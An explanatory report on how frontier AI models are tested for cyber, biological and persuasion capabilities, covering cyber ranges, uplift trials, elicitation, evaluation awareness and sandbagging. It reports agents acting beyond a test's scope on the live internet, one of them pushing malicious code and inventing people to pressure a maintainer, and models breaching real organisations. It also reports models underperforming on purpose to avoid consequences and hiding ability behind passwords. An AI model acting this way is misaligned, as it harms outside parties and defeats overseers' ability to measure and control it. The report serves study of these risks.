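AISI's The Last Ones tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack over many hours, whereas puzzles and single flaws test only parts of one. The model starts by surveying a simulated company network, and its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. To get there, it has to exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and take apart an unfamiliar program to see how it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has a standard set of security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. On attempts that long, it has to condense its record of earlier work because the full record doesn't fit in its context window.

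Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, AISI's other range from that period, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It has fewer steps than The Last Ones, but models took longer to beat it. GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, by the time the later Mythos Preview checkpoint finished Cooling Tower.

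In ranges like these, the designers plant a route in which a weakness on one machine leads to a password for another, and so on to the end. This makes failures much easier to interpret, because unless the range was built incorrectly, a model that fails has missed something it could have found. The designers can also estimate how long the route would take a person, which is where AISI's figure of 20 expert hours comes from, and record how far along it each attempt got.

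The drawback is that the designers have guaranteed a way through, which a real attacker cannot count on. A real company's mistakes are scattered and may never connect. The later checkpoint's six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones are evidence that it can find and follow a long route where one exists. They do not mean that it would break into six in ten companies, or even six in ten badly run ones. Estimating how often real networks contain such a route requires evidence about companies, which further attempts on the range cannot provide.

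### What partial credit shows and hides

AISI counts how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes, as well as whether it finishes. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Without partial credit, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and a regulator would have had much less warning before the first complete run.

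Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps may not describe a typical attempt. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The steps also differ in difficulty. One might take an expert a few minutes and another several hours, so a model that completes 22 of them has not necessarily done two-thirds of the work.

Stalls cause a more serious problem. Because the route is a sequence, an attempt that stops at step 18 doesn't show whether the model would have found steps 19 to 32 easy or impossible. Mythos Preview stalled this way in the IT part of Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint's three complete runs don't establish that the April version could have handled the industrial steps, because the newer checkpoint was a stronger model in general.

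When a model gets stuck partway through an attack, testers can start some attempts at a later step. For example, if the model cannot steal a password, they can give it the password and see what it does next. These attempts measure the later steps, but testers should report them separately because they don't show that the model can carry out the entire attack alone. They do show how much a modest amount of human help would benefit an attacker, which may be what a regulator wants to know.

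### Taking the planted route away

If nobody has planted a route, a success means that the model found a weakness the system's owners did not know about. This is much stronger evidence of the ability that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. But a failure becomes much weaker evidence of inability, because the system may have been secure. Testers also can't count the steps a model completes, since nobody knows the route in advance. They have to define success by where the model ends up, for example by whether it can read another user's files.

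AISI tried this on a staging copy of its own computing platform. One model found a chain of five independent steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users clicking on anything. Finding it cost under £150 in tokens, and the entire project cost under £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

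In one respect this is more impressive than finishing The Last Ones, because no designer had arranged for the steps to connect, though the route was far shorter. But it is one success against one platform, and the weakness came from a misconfiguration. As with Hugging Face's systems, nobody can say whether the platform counts as hardened without a list of required controls to check it against.

AISI's hardened Zero Energy range is also a step toward more realistic tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds a second AI agent that can defend the network during the attack. The attacking model starts with only the address of an entry point, without a network map or passwords. This setup is more realistic than a poorly secured network with no defender. However, the result now also depends on how good the defender is, so one model may look more dangerous than another because it faced a weaker defender.

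### Using current products

Current products running in a laboratory are the most realistic targets that testers can use without attacking anyone. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, uses such targets in its FrontierCyber suite, which has no planted flaws or set attack routes. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that one browser target ran with a major protection turned off.

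OpenAI's Sandbox Bench uses real vulnerabilities, all but one of them zero-days, and is easy to score because each of its 22 challenges has a hidden flag. The challenges are built around the kinds of software that OpenAI uses inside its own systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1. Astra beat 4 of the 5 challenges involving runtimes, the programs that run other programs' code, but only 5 of the 14 involving software that reads files of various formats. OpenAI says none of this software is the only barrier protecting its systems, so a success here would not by itself let a model out. The company wanted to know which parts of the outermost layer to strengthen.

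Products also change during testing. If a manufacturer issues an update between one model's test and the next, the second model is tested on a different problem. Irregular compared Astra and Sol fairly by using the same snapshot of its suite for both. But after a year or so, the products in a snapshot will no longer be current and will have many published flaws.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

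Cutting off internet access makes a test less like a real attack, but leaving it on lets a model that has been told to hack something reach computers outside the test. Leaving it on went wrong several times in 2026, not counting the Hugging Face attack.

At Anthropic, misconfiguration let models reach real organisations during evaluations. The company found this in a review of its evaluation runs and disclosed at the end of July that the models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Such errors are dangerous partly because the people running the test think the network is sealed, so they have less reason to watch what leaves it.

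AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the models didn't have to break out of the test environment to get online. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

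In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, so AISI's security team noticed the problem through general monitoring of the institute's systems. The team shut everything down within about an hour of the alert.

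The test's design contributed to the agents' behavior. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. A planted route is supposed to prevent this, but the agent did not know it had one. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

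The incident also made the test less reliable as a measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files they could reuse. Later agents found these, so their runs were no longer independent attempts, and a count of their successes would have partly reflected the first agent's work.

AISI has tightened internet access and monitors tests as they run. Its cyber ranges used to allow internet access by default, but testers must now justify giving it to a model. AISI also said it was adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It tested Astra on a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout and doesn't let the model install software during a run. Irregular also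 tested Astra without public internet access.

These changes make the test less realistic. A model that needs a tool nobody installed will fail regardless of its skill, whereas an attacker at home could download the tool. Testers can load a large collection of tools and documentation beforehand, but they have to guess what a model will need, and a more capable model may need something they didn't think of. For most tests the loss of realism seems justified, because the changes guard against an attack on a stranger's computer, and testers can note in their report that the score may be slightly low.

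AISI's view is that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect it. This is surely right for a dangerous-capability test, where the testers have turned safeguards off and don't yet know what the model can do. Better-behaved models might make strict isolation less necessary, though, and there is some evidence that models are improving. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model was not supposed to touch. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in roughly half the runs, and Astra never did.

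### Reporting the flaws that tests find

When a test turns up a zero-day, the testers have information that attackers could use to harm many people. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and withholds the details until they have had a chance to fix the flaw. OpenAI said it was doing this with the two zero-days that Astra used on the replacement for ExploitBench. It has also withheld the names of the software in Sandbox Bench, and Irregular describes its findings only in general terms.

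This makes the most important results the hardest to check. An outsider can look up any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws and judge how serious it was. For a new flaw in an unnamed product, they have to take the tester's word that the flaw is severe and that the product was well defended, at least until the fix comes out. Testers could partly solve this by letting a few independent experts see the details in confidence and publish their opinion.

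Maintainers also face a growing number of vulnerability reports. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview was announced. Testers who report more flaws can at least confirm that each one is real before reporting it and suggest a fix. After some of its tests, OpenAI had Astra write the vulnerability reports and patches.

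## Measuring what the model adds to what people can do

In most cyber tests, the model carries out the attack itself, but a language model can't do the laboratory work that biology requires. One concern is that a novice who would fail to make a dangerous virus alone would succeed with a model's help. Testing the model alone can't show whether this is true, because the model may be able to answer a question that the novice never thinks to ask, or may give a wrong answer that the novice can't recognise.

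People using a model can also do better than the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience several models and a series of hard problems to solve at a computer. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Testing only the models would have overestimated the novices' score on the first test and underestimated it on the second.

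An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people succeed at a task. Testers divide similar people into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how many succeed. If 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it, testers can report the uplift as a difference of 5 percentage points or a ratio of 1.5. When very few people succeed without the model, the ratio can be large even though the difference is small.

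### Designing the trial

Uplift trials borrow their design from medicine, and guidance written for AI trials is recent, with *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* appearing in May 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

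The threat pathway determines who should take part. Hong and colleagues studied amateurs, so they accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many knew the subject but were new to laboratory work. A trial about trained attackers would need trained participants, and its result could be quite different because a professional can catch mistakes in the model's advice that a beginner would follow.

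An independent statistician used a computer program to randomly assign 77 people to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. If participants had chosen their own groups, the more confident ones might have picked the models, and nobody could have separated their ability from the models' contribution. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

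The comparison group determines what the trial measures. When testers compare the model with the internet alone, they measure everything that AI adds. When they compare it with an older model that is already public, they measure only what the new release adds, which may be closer to what a developer wants to know before releasing it. But ten successive models could each add a little, and no single comparison would look alarming even if the total were large.

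Hong and colleagues gave their comparison group only the internet, and keeping such a group free of AI is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants may use chatbots after hours, and that people who know each other may share what they learn. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools and messaging on the study's devices and put the two groups in separate rooms. Four people in the internet group still admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

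The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. They had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

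Hong and colleagues preregistered the main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. With five tasks and several ways of scoring each, they could otherwise have made dozens of comparisons, and a few would have favoured the models by luck. They made one change after the trial, lowering the standard for virus production because the supplies they had provided made the original standard unrealistic. But they did this before the analysts learned who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to suit the result.

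### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did a little better on most of the separate tasks. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Task | Success rate with models ÷ success rate with internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
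| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids accurately | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison is less reliable because the people who kept coming may have differed between the groups.

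Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the group without them. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but not to have helped more people finish within eight weeks.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This analysis uses much more of the data than a comparison of the nine completed sequences would, but it deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

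The 1.4-fold gain also applies to only one task, whereas an attacker has to complete many. For the core sequence, the same statistical model estimates a gain of only about 1.3-fold, and the interval (0.69 to 2.35) again includes no effect. If the 1.4-fold gain multiplied independently over three tasks, the total would be about 2.7-fold.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it. A result that isn't significant can mean that the model makes no difference or that the trial was too small to detect the difference, and the interval helps to distinguish these. For the core sequence, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group would have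 been ahead.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish, many more than did. At the expected rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. Experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard formula shows how many people a better trial would need. Suppose that 6.6% succeed with the internet alone, and that the model truly doubles this to 13.2%. Call these rates p₁ and p₂. The number of people in each group is approximately:

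n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). The expression in square brackets is about 0.176, and the squared difference between the rates is about 0.00436, so the trial needs roughly 320 people per group, or 640 in total. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, not for a difference in either direction, which would reduce the requirement to about 250 per group.

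At 39 four-hour sessions each, 640 people would spend nearly 100,000 hours in the laboratory. Larger effects are much cheaper to find:

| True success rate with the model | Increase over 6.6% | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | 2 times | about 320 |
| 19.8% | 3 times | about 100 |
| 33.0% | 5 times | about 30 |

The trial was therefore large enough for its results to make a fivefold uplift from these models very unlikely. This is useful because, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold result in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But the results give little reassurance to a regulator who cares about a twofold uplift.

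Testers can also learn more from each participant by recording how far they progress, as Hong and colleagues did with the 22 steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, goes further and recommends giving up on statistical power and instead describing in detail how AI changes what people do. One of its reasons is that nobody was yet using these trials for go/no-go decisions. That reason is weaker now that developers tie safeguards and releases to capability findings. A description of how people used the model can help explain a result, but anyone deciding whether a threshold has been crossed still needs to know how large the effect might be.

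### Why written tests give a different picture

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick all the correct ones and no others. Virologists who could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues, averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The testing group METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, but that this left open whether a novice could use the model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

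o3 was one of the models available to Hong and colleagues' participants, few of whom finished the core sequence. Part of the explanation is that an expert wrote the test questions. They describe the problem in the right terms and include the relevant details, whereas a novice with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong and decide what to mention. The test also leaves out tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique.

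Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the results. Growing cells supposedly depends heavily on it, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave people wrong sequences and recommended wrong supplies, although they could in principle do this part of the work on a screen. The people with models ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. A newer model might correct these errors without getting any better at teaching manual skills.

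The laboratory trial did not test whether people could buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a single project. It also provides little evidence about what a skilled biologist could do with the same models.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls good scores on written tests "highly ambiguous", and leading models now get them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the virology test, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the company's assessment.

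### Trials at a computer, and developers' own trials

Zhang and colleagues tested how people perform with models, but their study did not include laboratory work. The 57 participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, slightly above experts' 22.2% without AI. The models' safeguards were on, but about 90% of participants using models gave no sign of difficulty with them, so refusals probably reduced the measured uplift only a little.

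The headline figure, that models made novices "4.16×" more accurate, is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The design was also weaker than Hong and colleagues', because ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern, not at random.

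Even so, the uplift was much larger than in the laboratory study, which used models from the same period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. This seems right, although the two studies also differed in their participants and how long the tasks took.

One of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a long virology design problem, showed no uplift. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the paper containing the key method, so the group without models did not have to find it online.

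Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) examined seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported trials with people by mid-2025. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Trials with groups this small can detect a very large uplift but will often miss a moderate one.

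Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials on Mythos Preview in 2026. In the first, participants wrote a virology protocol. Those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. But people using the still older Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance or to who took part. The second trial concerned a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, reports that graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out.

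### Persuasion, where testers can measure the outcome itself

Nobody can ethically measure how many weapons people build with a model's help. Persuasion is easier to study, because testers can let a model persuade people to do something harmless and count how many do it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave online participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with an AI that discussed an unrelated topic.

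The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude's advantage of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1, far more precise than any estimate in the biology trials. A typical conversation took only ten minutes, so the researchers could include 2,888 people.

This comparison is between a model and people, so it doesn't measure how much people gain from using a model. It shows what a campaign could gain by replacing its fundraisers, which may be how someone would actually use the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to measuring uplift in an earlier experiment, in which they gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters became only 1.0 percentage point more persuasive, and the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero. But they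 had to write their own messages with copying and pasting disabled, whereas a real propagandist could send what the model wrote.

Real donations are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small decision. The study doesn't show whether a model could cause the harms people fear, such as getting someone to hand over their savings or change their vote. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect from the earlier conversations.

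### Slow trials, paid volunteers and harmless substitutes

Critics of uplift trials point out that the model tested is often out of date by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. Medical trials have the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint.

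A finding that a model gives novices little uplift may not hold for the next model released, but a finding of large uplift remains useful because novices will probably get at least as much from a stronger model. Developers can keep trial results useful for longer by giving the same models written tests, which shows what scores went with what uplift. They can then run only the written tests on later models. But one trial provides a single point of comparison, so they would need to repeat the trial and the tests together from time to time.

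The question a trial is meant to answer can also change while the trial is under way. In a September 2026 review of Anthropic's biological risk assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the company already treats several models as a significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic now asks whether models can replace experts or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR urges it to run larger evaluations with people, but the participants would have to be experts, who are scarcer and more expensive than undergraduates.

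Another objection is that paid volunteers are not determined attackers. An attacker might work for a year, recruit a friend, and try every available model. About 40% of Hong and colleagues' participants who had access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. But the participants scored well above average on a reasoning test, and they had a free laboratory and didn't have to avoid the police. More motivation would probably raise the success rate in both groups, so it wouldn't obviously increase the uplift. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence, because those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

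Testers can reduce the problem by paying participants for success as well as attendance, training them to use the model well, and giving them more time. They can also include a few people who are skilled at working with models, to see what such users could achieve.

The harmless substitute may also be easier or harder than the real task. Hong and colleagues made the DNA task easier by simplifying it, but harder by barring participants from asking anyone for help, which a real attacker might well do. Misjudging the difficulty can distort the comparison between the groups, because if nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails, the trial can detect little effect from the model. Before the trial, testers should therefore run a pilot large enough to estimate how many people succeed without AI, and have specialists compare the substitute with the real task step by step.

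## Drawing out what the model can do

A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability, because a model that fails a task may have refused, lacked a tool, run out of tokens or failed on purpose. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between that score and the one better handling would have produced. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model is really a claim "about a testing configuration" if it leaves out the method of elicitation.

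### What raises a score, and which attackers could do the same

Testers usually start by removing the model's safeguards, because otherwise a refusal can look like an inability. The developer can switch off the screening programs and supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse. Any reasonably skilled user can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but an attacker trying to get around a closed model's safeguards has to steal the weights or find a jailbreak.

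Testers next give the model tools and a scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools, keeps its notes and lets it try again after a mistake. Almost any attacker can download a general-purpose scaffold. Building a specialised one used to require a good engineer, but a strong model can now do some of that work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones and raised their scores. GPT-5.4-mini gained more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was better to begin with. The tasks involved working out what people believe and want, so the gain may not be the same size for hacking. On one test, the best scaffolds had turned the questions into rules that gave the answers. Testers who build a scaffold around their own test can make the same mistake and overstate what the model would do elsewhere.

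Further training on similar tasks can also draw out a model's abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single correct worked answer from a test, and some models' scores on that test rose by about 10 percentage points. An attacker who wanted to do the same would need good examples and either the weights or access to a developer's training service. A state that had stolen the weights would have what it needed, but a criminal with an ordinary chatbot subscription would not.

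Finally, a human expert can steer the model, pointing it to the promising part of a network or telling it to abandon a bad idea. Intelligence services and professional criminal groups have such experts, unlike a lone novice. Whether steering belongs in the test depends on the threshold. A steered success would not count towards OpenAI's Critical level, but it would be highly relevant to a regulator assessing how much the model helps a skilled team.

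### More tokens and more attempts

Almost every attacker can buy more tokens. Until late 2025, testers had little reason to buy more because models got stuck early and longer runs mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that newer models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

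AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. A regulator who applied the 15% standard from the water company example would clear this model at the lower budget and restrict it at the higher one. But the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, so testing quickly gets expensive.

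*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured the effect in other fields. AISI's researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than testers normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain from the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
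| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two tests varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gain on TerminalBench isn't very informative, because the limit rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench is better evidence that extra tokens don't always help, since scores barely changed after a 600-fold increase. None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, but on AISI's cyber puzzles all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

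Newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets, solving harder problems more reliably. A low token limit can therefore hide some of the progress between generations. This is a problem for developers who clear a new model by comparing it with an older one, because the two may look similar only when tokens are limited.

Repeated attempts also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25.2 points between their first submission and their best result when they learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they didn't. In a real attack, a hacker usually knows at once whether a stolen password works, but a novice following laboratory advice may wait weeks for a result and still not know which step went wrong. Testers should therefore provide feedback in most cyber tests, but only sparingly in tests of biological advice.

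On The Last Ones, AISI found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected further gains with a larger token budget. The June study tested five models on the same range, and three were still improving at the limit. The other two levelled off, apparently because Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was already completing most of the steps. A flat curve doesn't establish an upper bound, since the model might make further progress with a better scaffold.

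### How much effort is enough

Testers could always try another tool or another round of training, so they need a rule for when to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends looking for the score that the model could reach with about as much extra work as "a motivated bad actor would carry out". The paper also discusses putting in more effort than any likely attacker would, but describes this as probably too conservative and leaves the right amount as an open question.

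It is sensible to plan for the strongest actor in the threat pathway rather than a typical one. In the water company example, that is an unskilled criminal with $10,000, so the testers need not train the model further or steer it, but they should give it more tokens than many tests allow. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so $10,000 would pay for more than 160 of even the most expensive runs. If the regulator is worried about a foreign intelligence service, the testers need all the methods.

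Irregular suggests using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is very high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is reasonable for modelling criminals who want cheap break-ins and don't mind which target they hit, but too low for an attacker who wants one particular target and will pay far more to reach it. Testers can cover both cases by publishing success rates across the whole range of budgets, as the June study recommends, so that readers can find the budget that matches the attacker they have in mind.

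Even if testers match today's attackers, they need a margin above the measured score, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release and tokens may get cheaper. Developers also keep improving the model itself, as the jump between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview showed. AISI points out that such jumps don't always require a new release, so a developer who updates a model after testing may use up the margin without noticing.

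Nobody has established how large the margin should be. One way to estimate it is to retest a year-old model with current scaffolds and budgets and see how much its score has risen. The margin should be larger for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them when someone discovers a better technique. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retest it regularly and tighten access.

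### When a model recognises the test

More tokens and better tools won't reveal an ability that the model is hiding. To hide it only during tests, a model must be able to tell a test from real use, a skill researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this by showing models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asking which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each company's family of closed models the newest did best.

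Measurement flaws can account for some of this apparent skill. Li and colleagues found that models tended to judge transcripts differently depending on which model had written them, and had to correct for this. Open models also seem to be worse at spotting tests. The best one in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) scored 0.714 on an older set of transcripts, below the human score of 0.819. Training a model to follow instructions improved its detection by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07. Developers may find it hard to avoid evaluation awareness because it comes partly from the training that makes a model useful.

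A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily think about being tested unprompted. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an experimental training run in which a model came to do this more often. The share of samples in which it reasoned that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves well) rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) explains that the run was part of o3's training, before any safety training. On capability tests, this kind of reasoning stayed at zero, so the rise is not evidence that o3's dangerous-capability scores were too low.

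A more worrying result for capability testers comes from an experiment in the same research, in which the model learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as OpenAI not deploying it. The finished o3 took the misaligned action of underperforming in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at an earlier stage of training. A normal test would not make the incentive so obvious, but developers publish their thresholds, and a model that recognised a dangerous-capability test could perhaps work out the consequences itself.

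### Checking for deliberate underperformance

OpenAI says that Astra was able to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, without being detected in adversarial tests.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a game to test how well investigators can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that those two models still had the ability. A second team had to find the two sandbaggers without knowing how the models had been trained. It spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different instructions and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly and mistook all three normal models for sandbaggers.

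The investigators then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two correctly, but further training was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models had hidden it. Training on a single correct worked answer restored full performance in both sandbaggers, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a jump in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

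A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know what the model can do, and may need the same safeguards whether or not the earlier low score was deliberate. But training can raise a score past the model's original level. On one hacking test, training raised a sandbagging model's score by about 35 points, while the password recovered only 13. An attacker who couldn't train the model might never reach the higher score, so testers should report results with and without training.

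Investigators can compare a model with related models to see roughly how much improvement is normal. The team gave the same training to a weaker model that it knew to be honest, and that model's score on one test rose by 10 points. A similar rise in a suspect model was therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. Developers can also compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints. If a later version is better at ordinary programming but worse at hacking, they should look more closely, though safety training could also explain the difference.

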